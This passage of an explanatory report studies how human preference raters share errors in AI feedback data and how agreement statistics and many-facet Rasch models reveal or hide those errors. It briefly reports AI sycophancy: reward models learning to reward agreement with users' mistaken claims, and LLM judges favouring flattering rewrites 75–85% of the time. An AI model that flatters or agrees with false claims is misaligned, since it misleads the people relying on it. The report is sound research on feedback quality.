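| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The tilt is small overall, and ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the tilt comes from cases where the user was right, which is not a fault in the raters. The 23.4-point margin for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is worrying. Across all kinds of claims, the margin on Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

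Shapira and colleagues suspected that raters are most likely to reward a misconception when they wrote the prompt themselves. The contrast between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and HH-RLHF, where crowd workers play the part of a user, fits that suspicion. Community Alignment doesn't fit, because its raters slightly penalised agreement with invalid moral claims even though, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), they also judge answers to their own prompts. This comparison is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways, including the models that wrote the responses.

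Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated sycophancy and found that people had no overall preference for it. People picked the response rewritten to agree and flatter about half the time, whereas LLM judges picked it 75–85% of the time. The prompts contained opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, but the research team had generated them, so the raters had no stake in being agreed with. An even split can also hide strong traits that cancel out, with some raters drawn to flattery and others put off by it. Each participant could judge at most three pairs per attribute, which is too few to show whether this happened.

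The later work therefore supports the conclusion that some groups of raters reward agreement with some mistaken claims, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the raters and what they are rating. This conclusion is narrower than the one people often attribute to Sharma and colleagues.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters who lack relevant knowledge can make plain errors, because the better answer is knowable. Sharma and colleagues also offered people a choice between a well-written response that confirmed a user's misconception and one that corrected it. People tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, names knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases as major reasons reward models put too much weight on length and agreement and too little on factual correctness.

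*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares pairwise preferences between answers to clinical vignettes (short descriptions of a patient's case) with ratings of the same answers on criteria that matter for safety. Answers that ranked higher on preference did worse on those criteria, and winning answers were systematically longer. The pattern held for both short and long vignettes, although inaccurate and harmful answers were much more common on the long ones. Cautious behaviour, such as escalating the case or declining to answer, was rare in both.

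This is a bias towards error, since a harmful medical answer is worse whatever the reader's taste. Its cause is less certain. Length is the obvious explanation, but the correlations alone don't show that length misled anyone. For example, the models that wrote longer answers may also have made more mistakes.

Expert knowledge only partly protects against errors. The attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study had substantial experience, yet a third of their original choices went against the intended order of quality. Some of those choices may have been sound, because the order came from the prompts, not from verified facts about the documents. To distinguish a shared gap in knowledge from individual mistakes, a study would need several people to judge the same wrong answer, with the correct one already established.

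### Values and background

Differences in values are mostly differences of taste, and researchers can study them using datasets that record who the raters are. PRISM (2024) has over 1,500 raters and, according to *MixDPO* (2026), includes their demographic details and value profiles. The raters provided this information themselves, so analysts don't have to infer it from the labels.

Analysts tend to compare groups of raters because the number of labels per person limits what they can learn about an individual. The median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For a rater with no preference between lists and prose, the standard error of the share of picks for lists is about 11 percentage points over 19 relevant comparisons and about 6 over 67.

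Movva and colleagues tested whether letting the effect of a response attribute differ between groups of raters improved the prediction of labels in the Community Alignment dataset. The preference for lists varied with age, education and gender. Reactions to eco-friendly suggestions varied with country and politics, reactions to cultural or spiritual reflections with politics and education, and reactions to traditional, authority-respecting choices with country. This is some of the best available evidence that raters with a common background share tendencies. However, the team reported the statistical significance of these differences but not their size, and in a large dataset even a slight difference can pass a strict significance test.

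In PRISM and Community Alignment, people judge answers to prompts they wrote, so two raters seldom see the same responses. Only about 2% of Community Alignment conversations open with a ready-made prompt. If French and Indian raters choose differently, they may have different tastes or may be asking about different things. In DICES, a dataset from 2023, many raters from different demographic groups judge each conversation, so it is better suited to measuring how judgements of the same item vary. But DICES contains safety ratings, not choices between two responses.

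Labels can also suggest a value that the raters don't hold. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked, so the raters were penalising a digression. A reward model may still learn to penalise the subject, even on prompts where the environment matters.

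Conversely, real differences between raters can leave no trace in preference data when the responses are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* demonstrates this with simulated raters. An LLM judge labelled PRISM's response pairs by always choosing the response closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular-rational values. Standard training methods struggled to learn the value even from these consistent labels, because the two responses in a pair rarely differed on it. A lack of visible disagreement over values in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that its raters agree.

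### Unstable or absent opinions

Some labels may not express an opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the source of the earlier figures on inconsistent scores, examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. It classified 25 as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without holding a view. In one of these, a rater scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot. For instance, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The classification is a matter of interpretation and covers only cases where the scores were inconsistent.

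This kind of instability would be harmless if it cancelled out across raters. A second dataset, PluriHarms, can be used to check this because about 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues consider some of these prompts to be the same request in different words. For two such prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled almost completely in the averages, which were 48.2 and 49.3.

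For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share of raters (24%) gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two requests are equivalent, the group's 15-point shift is a shared error caused by wording. But one wording may describe a more dangerous act, in which case the raters were right to score them differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected for random sets of that rater's prompts. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. In the paper's main result, filtering out the most inconsistent raters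 flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

A simulation in the appendix repeatedly drew five raters and counted scores above 50 as votes for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the majority vote on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. A developer who removed either half would therefore change some labels.

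The direction of the lean is well supported, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. The measure counts any spread in a rater's scores within a theme as inconsistency, even though prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe cases may therefore look less reliable than one who calls everything on the theme harmful. The result could partly reflect some raters being harsher than others. There are no verified harm ratings to show which half is more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Developers also could not easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained very little of it.

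### Shared working conditions

Raters with little in common personally may still follow the same instructions, work for the same contractor and get tired on the same schedule. Instructions probably matter a good deal. Movva and colleagues found that responses refusing a request lost 31 points on Chatbot Arena, while responses going along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points in HH-RLHF. But Arena's voters are members of the public making their own requests, and HH-RLHF's raters were paid workers with a task to follow, so the difference could come from the instructions, the people or both.

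A reward model trained on Arena labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Reversing the 1,000 labels that most strongly reflected voters' dislike of refusals raised the score to 46.2% without harming the model's other abilities. The original labels expressed what the voters wanted, so they count as errors only by the developer's standard.

Workers who get feedback in the same way may also develop common habits. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compares 7 in-house workers with 24 external workers who had only indirect contact with the people requesting the work. Both groups wrote conversations based on retrieved passages. The external workers thought it less important to correct the system's choice of passages, and the paper suggests that indirect feedback kept them from noticing why this mattered.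 The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, and the workers weren't comparing responses, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that sustained fatigue and distress lead raters to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings at once and put off practical advice. The strain might come from prompts about abuse or self-harm in the preference work itself, or carry over from content moderation for the same contractor. Because it would affect colleagues at the same time, it could produce errors correlated between raters. But the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any effect on preference labels.

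The proposed audit plan includes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this would require access to company records. With rater identities and timestamps, an auditor could look for drift within a work session and for simultaneous changes across raters. Choices that stayed stable over time, after accounting for topic, model version and changes in instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

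Other predictions are that finished models will show the emotional style on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones. A planned pilot would test whether the proposed measures of style work by comparing three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts. It can't establish what causes the style. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for comparisons used in that model's training, so even a clear increase in the style after preference training would not be evidence of tired human raters.

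If many raters asked the same AI assistant which response was better and copied its answer, their labels would repeat its mistakes and together be little more informative than a single LLM judge's. Kohli's nine LLM judges already tended to make the same mistakes, and people copying from one model would do so even more often. Checking rater identities wouldn't reveal the problem, because the labels would still appear to come from many people. An auditor would need records of how the raters worked, or a comparison with labels collected under supervision without the assistant.

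## What agreement between raters shows and misses

When several people judge the same response or comparison, developers can measure how often the raters agree, and many report the agreement rate as a sign of good data. Low agreement reveals some problems, such as raters who click at random. But raters who share a trait can make the same mistakes, so high agreement can come from shared error as well as shared knowledge.

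### How the coefficients work

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 responses as harmful or harmless. The counts below are from a worked example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), with the categories renamed.

| | Rater A: harmful | Rater A: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: harmful | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: harmless | 10 | 50 | 60 |
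| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Percent agreement, A_o, is the share of responses on which the raters match: (20 + 50)/100 = 0.70. Some of these matches would occur even if neither rater read anything. Cohen's kappa discounts them:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A_e is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. "Chance" means that each rater keeps their own rate of using each label but assigns the labels at random. Rater A marks 30% of responses as harmful and rater B marks 40%, so A_e = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and κ = 0.16/0.46 = 0.35.

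Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here 0.30. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all raters' labels differ. The pool has 70 "harmful" and 130 "harmless" labels, so D_e = 2 × 70 × 130/(200 × 199) = 0.457 and α = 0.34. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which is why *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses it for scores of student answers. It can also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient for several raters, also calculates chance agreement from a common pool of labels. With 100 items, three raters and two categories, kappa typically differs from alpha by about 0.001.

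Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha when a small sample represents a large labelling project, because differences in raters' habits make the labels harder for other raters to reproduce. They also see a use for kappa, which discounts part of the disagreement these differences cause. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust than if two optimists say it. Similarly, a choice between two answers deserves more trust when a rater who likes long answers and one who dislikes them both make it.

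For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than between raters of the same response. Differences between responses include the raters' shared error as well as true quality. If true quality and each rater's error both have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the ICC is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is again the correlation between raters' errors. The ICC rises from 0.50 with independent errors to 0.65 at ρ = 0.3, although no individual score is more accurate. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of several, and is higher for the average.

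### Why skewed labels depress kappa

If 95% of labels fall into one category, two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Safety labels are often this skewed. Suppose two raters both flag the same 2 responses out of 100 as harmful, and each also flags 4 that the other passes. They agree on 92% of responses, but kappa is only 0.29. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's flags that the other confirms, which here is 2 out of 6.

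Some researchers therefore report other coefficients. PABAK, an adjusted version of kappa, fixes chance agreement at one half for two categories, and Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as the labels become more skewed. In the example, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked a set of annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067 and a PABAK of 0.853. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether points made by human peer reviewers were correct, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81.

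These alternatives are reasonable summaries of how often raters match overall, but they are poor evidence that raters can recognise the rare category, which a developer collecting safety labels usually needs them to do. In that case, a low kappa is a useful warning.

Skew is less of a problem for comparisons. If the order of the two responses is random, raters pick the first one about half the time, so A_e is 0.5 and κ = 2A_o − 1. The InstructGPT raters' 73% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46.

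Kappa depends on how the analyst records the picks. Suppose two raters each pick the longer response 80% of the time, and their picks are otherwise independent. They agree on 68% of comparisons. If the responses appear in random order and the analyst records picks as "first" or "second", kappa is 0.36. If the analyst records the same picks as "longer" or "shorter", chance agreement is also 68% and kappa is zero. Only the second coding treats the agreement produced by the raters' shared preference for length as chance. Neither kappa depends on whether the longer responses were better.

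### High agreement with low accuracy

In the earlier vote example, raters were right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 40% of the time on the 20% of comparisons where a shared trait inclined them towards the worse response. Two such raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. That happens on 68% of ordinary comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²) and 52% of affected ones (0.4² + 0.6²), or 64.8% overall. With response order randomised, kappa is 0.30. The table shows the effect of changing only the accuracy on the affected comparisons.

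| Right on affected comparisons | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.5% | 0.45 | 65% |
| 40% | 64.8% | 0.30 | 72% |
| 80% (no trait) | 68.0% | 0.36 | 80% |
| 95% | 72.5% | 0.45 | 83% |

Strengthening the shared trait until raters are right only 5% of the time on the comparisons it affects raises kappa from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers overall accuracy from 72% to 65%. Raters who are right 95% of the time on those comparisons have the same kappa.

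If all comparisons were equally hard and raters' errors were independent, 72.5% agreement would imply that each rater was right about 84% of the time, from solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.725. The InstructGPT raters agreed at almost the same rate, 73%. Without those assumptions, that rate is compatible with 84% accuracy, 65% accuracy, and many values in between.

Breaking agreement down by attribute can help an analyst spot a possible shared bias. In the first row of the table, kappa is 0.36 on ordinary comparisons and 0.81 on affected ones. If agreement is much higher when one response is much longer than the other, raters may be following length. But they may also find those comparisons easy, and only someone who knows the right answers can tell which.

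### Screening raters by agreement

Developers often drop raters who disagree with the majority too often. This removes careless raters, but it can also concentrate a shared trait.

In a hypothetical large workforce, 70% of raters have the strong trait from the table's first row and 30% don't. Both groups match the majority on 80% of ordinary comparisons. On affected comparisons the majority is wrong, and raters with the trait match it 95% of the time, while the others match it 20% of the time. Overall, the match rates are 83% and 68%, compared with 50% for a rater who clicks at random. If a developer drops everyone below 70%, this removes both the random clickers and every rater without the trait. Excluding random clickers from the calculation, the filter raises kappa from 0.33 to 0.45 but lowers the accuracy of a typical label from 69.5% to 65%.

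If only 30% of the workforce had the trait, the majority would be right on affected comparisons, and the same rule would remove the raters who had it. Screening by agreement therefore reduces errors shared by a minority of raters but increases errors shared by a majority, and the developer can't tell from the agreement figures which case applies.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such screening on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified spammers, people who answer without doing the task. One was a version of the safety dataset DICES, with 19 spammers among 123 raters, and the other was a survey of crowd workers, with 40 among 207. One screening method ranked raters by their average kappa with everyone else. On DICES, it classified raters slightly better than removing nobody, but only when it removed few raters, and it worked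 best at 2–4%. On the survey, it never did better than removing nobody. Every method they tested eventually moved the average label away from that of the genuine raters.

Most of the spammers gave answers statistically similar to everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat a single answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with others quite well. Randomising the order of responses catches a rater who always picks the first one, but not a rater who always picks the one with a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that lists won 65.5% of the time, so a rater who always picked the list without reading would have matched that share of the labels, about as often as two ordinary raters agree in the vote example.

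Both datasets in the screening study concern matters of opinion, where losing dissenters is itself harmful. The spammer labels may also contain mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other signals, such as the time a rater spends on each task and test questions with known answers. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) also suggest that when a minority group systematically disagrees with the majority, standard models of rater quality can score good raters from that group as bad ones.

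*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practice, argues that high agreement scores require removing raters or labels that diverge from the rest. This accurately describes some filtering procedures, but it is too strong as a general claim because clearer instructions can also raise agreement.

### Random and systematic disagreement

A reward model learns patterns, so the kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed this with simulated data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a true label from five categories, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human rater. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

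When the errors were random, the network could ignore them even at very low kappa, and it scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated rater overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. Because the test labels contained the same overuse, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy below a certain kappa, which was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly. With weaker relationships, the inflation appeared at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers in the field considered tolerable, and with the weakest it could appear even above 0.8.

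The simulation covers only one simple kind of systematic error, but the mechanism also applies to preference data. If raters favour longer responses, a reward model that learns to reward length will score higher when developers test it on held-out labels from the same raters.

Reidsma and Carletta advise analysts to look for patterns in disagreements by taking the items on which two raters differ and testing whether their labels are associated. This test doesn't work for picks between two responses, because the two labels on a disputed comparison are always opposite. An analyst could instead check whether raters disagree more often when the responses differ in length, or whether the same rater tends to pick the longer response in those disputes. That might reveal a trait that only one rater has. A strong trait that both raters share mostly produces agreement, so it leaves few disputes to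 examine.

Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement coefficients can't certify data for machine learning, but they defend measuring agreement as a way to find problems in the labeling. If raters can't reproduce one another's labels, either some of them are wrong or the instructions don't suit the task, and developers need to know that before they consider what a model might learn. Low agreement is therefore a good sign of carelessness or vague instructions. High agreement is not very informative unless the raters work independently from written instructions, because people who discuss hard cases or have worked with the researchers for years may agree in ways that a new rater could not reproduce.

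### Agreement in recent preference data

Unlike many preference datasets, Community Alignment has enough raters judging the same prompts to measure agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

Reported agreement is typically moderate. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 comparisons between replies in dementia-care conversations, and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 and an alpha of 0.59. A convention common in medicine calls a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate", while Krippendorff considers 0.8 the minimum for serious purposes. *MindTailor* (2026) cites figures for MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, on which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a label and 81% when they didn't.

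Much higher figures can come from filtering. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response for helpfulness. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the instructions, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three ratings, out of up to five, that agreed most. Dropping the responses on which raters still differed widely raised it to 0.791. By then, they had discarded about half of all the ratings. Clearer instructions probably explain some of the improvement, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the filtering.

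Keeping only the three most similar labels can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three of them will always match, so the three labels kept will agree perfectly. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer2, which used a five-point scale and averaged 3.4 raters per item. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reports a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. That figure measures agreement among the remaining labels and is little guide to how well the raters agreed before filtering.

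Agreement within a workforce can also hide a habit its members share. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one contractor mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often gave slight ones. Kappa was above 0.85 in both groups. The team suspects the first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

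### What to publish

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 recent papers and found that they rarely state how they handled ties, invalid answers and abstentions. It also proves that five common statistics, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, are equal when the data have two categories, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting one of the five, together with accuracy and kappa.

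Their checklist also includes the type of scale, the treatment and frequency of ties, and the level at which the analyst averaged the results. The level can greatly change the result. If kappa is 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one, pooling all the decisions might give about 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55.

Researchers disagree about whether to report kappa on skewed data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1, whereas *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement. Publishing the full table of counts, which Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend, largely resolves this disagreement because readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

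The checklist is for developers who validate an LLM judge against human labels, and it assumes that those labels are reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this assumption is weak for subjective tasks. Following the checklist makes agreement figures easier to interpret, but it doesn't help detect errors that the human raters share.

The table of counts also shows whether a judge is strict or lenient. Kappa and the correlations can't show this, because they stay the same if the judge's false alarms and misses trade places. Correlations between numerical scores also miss differences in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges mark Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart.

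## Many-facet Rasch models and rater severity

Differences in strictness like those between Sunkavalli's LLM judges are an old problem in exam grading. The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre set out in 1989, estimates how severe each rater is and corrects the scores for it. A facet is anything that affects a score, such as the response, the criterion or the rater.

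### From test questions to rated responses

The model grew out of a simpler one for test questions. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch described the probability P that person n answers question i correctly using only the person's ability, θ_n, and the question's difficulty, δ_i:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ_n − δ_i

The left side is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. A person whose ability is one logit above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 73% of the time, just as a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning in the Bradley–Terry model.

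Ratings have more than two outcomes, so later researchers applied the same idea to neighbouring points on a scale. If P_k is the probability of a score of k, then

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − τ_k

where the threshold τ_k measures how hard it is to get a k instead of the score just below it. Linacre's version adds the rater:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_k

For AI outputs, θ_n is the quality of response n, δ_i is the difficulty of getting a high score on criterion i, and ρ_j is the severity of rater j. Factual accuracy might be harder than fluency, for example. Raising severity by one logit lowers a score exactly as much as reducing quality by one logit.

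Linacre's software adjusts its estimates until the expected total score of every response, criterion and rater equals the observed total, according to *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of Winsteps' manual for the program. The calculation uses only the ratings that were given, so raters don't all have to score everything. This suits reward-model feedback, where each rater sees a small part of the data.

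### Correcting scores from a lenient and a severe rater

Suppose raters score responses from 1 to 4, the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, and every criterion has a difficulty of 0. The average score then depends only on quality minus severity:

| θ − ρ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.60 | 2.02 | 2.50 | 2.98 | 3.40 |

A lenient rater gives response a an average of 3.40 over many criteria, and a severe rater gives response b an average of 2.98. Response a has the higher average, but the raters differ in severity. Both also scored a third response, c, which averaged 2.98 from the lenient rater and 2.02 from the severe one. In the table, these averages correspond to θ − ρ values of 1 and −1, so the raters' severities differ by 2 logits. If the analyst sets the average severity to zero, the lenient rater is at −1 and the severe rater at 1.

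The analyst can now correct the scores of a and b. A score of 3.40 means θ − ρ = 2, so the quality of a is 2 − 1 = 1. A score of 2.98 means θ − ρ = 1, so the quality of b is 1 + 1 = 2. A rater of average severity would have given 2.98 to a and 3.40 to b, so the correction reverses their order.

In real data, correcting for rater severity can change which of two writers scores higher. Thomas Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) analyses essays by 307 people who took a test of German as a foreign language. Two of 18 trained raters scored each essay on three criteria, using four levels coded from 2 to 5. One writer, whose essay went to the two most severe raters, averaged 4.33. Another, whose raters were both lenient, averaged 4.50. After correction, the first writer's score rose to 4.84 and the second's fell to 4.12.

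Correcting for rater severity would have moved 53 of the 307 writers (17.3%) up or down a level, even though raw and corrected scores had a correlation of 0.96. The raters were specialists with extensive training, but their severities still covered a range of 4.6 logits, about a third of the range of the writers' proficiency.

The two most severe raters gave the same level to 60% of the essays they both scored, and their weighted kappa of 0.67 tied for the highest among 14 pairs of raters. They agreed largely because they were severe in the same way.

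A correction for one essay is still uncertain. Each writer had only six scores, so the standard error of a writer's estimated proficiency was typically about 0.8 logits. The 3.1-logit gap between the two writers above is large enough to be fairly convincing, but many of the smaller corrections could be wrong.

### Linking raters through overlapping responses

The correction in the worked example depended on response c, because without it the analyst couldn't have known whether the second rater was severe or had received a worse response.

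Suppose one group of raters scores one set of responses, another group scores a different set, and nothing connects them. The analyst can add any number to the severities of the second group and the same number to the quality of all its responses without changing θ − ρ, the difference between quality and severity. The scores therefore fit equally well whether the second group is harsh and its responses are good, or the group is lenient and its responses are poor.

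Raters can be connected indirectly. If raters 1 and 2 score some of the same responses, and raters 2 and 3 score others in common, the analyst can compare raters 1 and 3 through rater 2. In the German test, one extra rater provided the links by scoring two essays from each of the other 17 raters' workloads. Without those scores, the raters would have formed three groups that the model couldn't place on a common scale. A developer who normally buys one label per response can therefore link its raters fairly cheaply by sending them all a small common set of responses.

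Random assignment provides a weaker link between raters. If each rater receives a large random sample of responses, the samples have about the same average quality, so differences between raters' average scores mostly reflect severity. This fails when raters choose their own topics or write their own prompts, as they do in PRISM.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected for an early project on training summarisers with human feedback. The data contain 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. Fifteen raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models trained in different ways, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

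They used a version of the model that gives each rater a personal set of thresholds, so it can measure centrality, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater with this habit gives the top score only to much better responses than other raters require, and the bottom score only to much worse ones, so that rater's thresholds are far apart. In the four-point example above, moving the thresholds to −4, 0 and 4 lowers the average score of a response with quality 2 from 3.40 to 3.00 and raises that of a response with quality −2 from 1.60 to 2.00. A single severity number couldn't produce both changes. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe, and that one of the severe raters also showed strong centrality.

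Correcting for these habits changed the ranking of the models. On raw averages, two supervised models ranked highest, with T5 first, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. A developer relying on the raw averages could have concluded that supervised training worked better.

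The new ranking warrants caution. Most raters scored summaries from all 19 sources for each article they worked on. In a fully balanced design, a severe rater lowers every source's average score about equally, which leaves the ranking much as it was. Fixed differences in severity therefore seem unlikely to explain all of the change. A Rasch-type model without rater parameters had already moved the best human-feedback model from third place to second, so part of the change came from converting scores to logits.

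Linking raters and sources is another concern. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source because a joint model with the source as an extra facet could not be estimated. Only 371 summaries had scores from more than one rater, so each model had about 20 to link as many as 15 raters. Comparing the sources also requires a common zero point across the 19 models, and the paper reports no link that would provide one. The paper calls the analysis a proof of concept, and it had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right.

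### Checking whether the model fits

A severity estimate is useful only if the rater is severe in a reasonably regular way. To check this, analysts compare each observed score x with the score e that the model expects, and divide by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that score:

z = (x − e) / √w

where w is the predicted variance. In the four-point example, a rater of average severity should give a response with quality 2 an average of 3.40. A score of 3 gives z = −0.7, which is unremarkable. A score of 1 gives z = −3.9, which is very surprising.

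Two common summaries of a rater's scores are outfit, the plain average of z², and infit, the average of z² weighted by w. A few extreme surprises strongly affect outfit, while infit responds more to many moderate ones. Both should be close to 1. Linacre suggests accepting values between 0.5 and 1.5, and other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

Fit statistics well above 1 indicate an erratic rater, or one who uses different standards from everyone else. Values well below 1 mean the rater's scores are too predictable. The rater may stay in the middle of the scale, let one general impression determine the scores on every criterion, or copy a colleague. Fit statistics can therefore help find some raters who contribute little independent information, including pairs who consult each other.

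The fit statistics infit and outfit can't detect a trait that all the raters share, because the Rasch model counts the trait's effect as part of the responses' quality. The expected scores then match the observed ones, so both statistics look normal.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to eight people's scores for 1,600 news summaries, and separately to 17 LLM judges' scores for the same summaries. Both fits passed the usual checks. The estimated reliability was 0.86 for the people and 0.95 for the LLM judges, although these figures overstate precision if raters share errors. Yet the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37, so the LLM judges were evidently measuring something rather different from what the people were, despite their higher reliability. The correlation was 0.69 between the three human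 experts and the seven larger LLMs, so the result depends heavily on who is on the panel.

Analysts can use the thresholds to check the rating scale, because the thresholds should rise from one score to the next. If the threshold for a 4 is lower than the threshold for a 3, then 3 is not the most likely score at any level of quality, and raters may not be using it as a distinct step between 2 and 4.

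Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this check on hate speech ratings. They started with a dataset in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. They asked nine LLMs the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. The LLMs' thresholds were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. On a set of 70 comments, however, Krippendorff's alpha among the LLMs was 0.72 for dehumanisation and 0.76 for violence. Raters can agree very well when they all choose "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree" and rarely use the options in between.

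The usual remedy for disordered thresholds is to merge neighbouring options. The dataset's creators had already reduced the genocide question from five options to two because the original scale didn't work for people either. The Council of Europe chapter notes that the model doesn't mathematically require ordered thresholds, so disorder is a reason to examine a scale but doesn't prove that the quality estimates are wrong.

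### Severity is only relative

Even when overlapping responses link all the raters, the data don't fix the general level of severity. Add a constant c to every rater's severity and to every response's quality:

(θ_n + c) − (ρ_j + c) = θ_n − ρ_j

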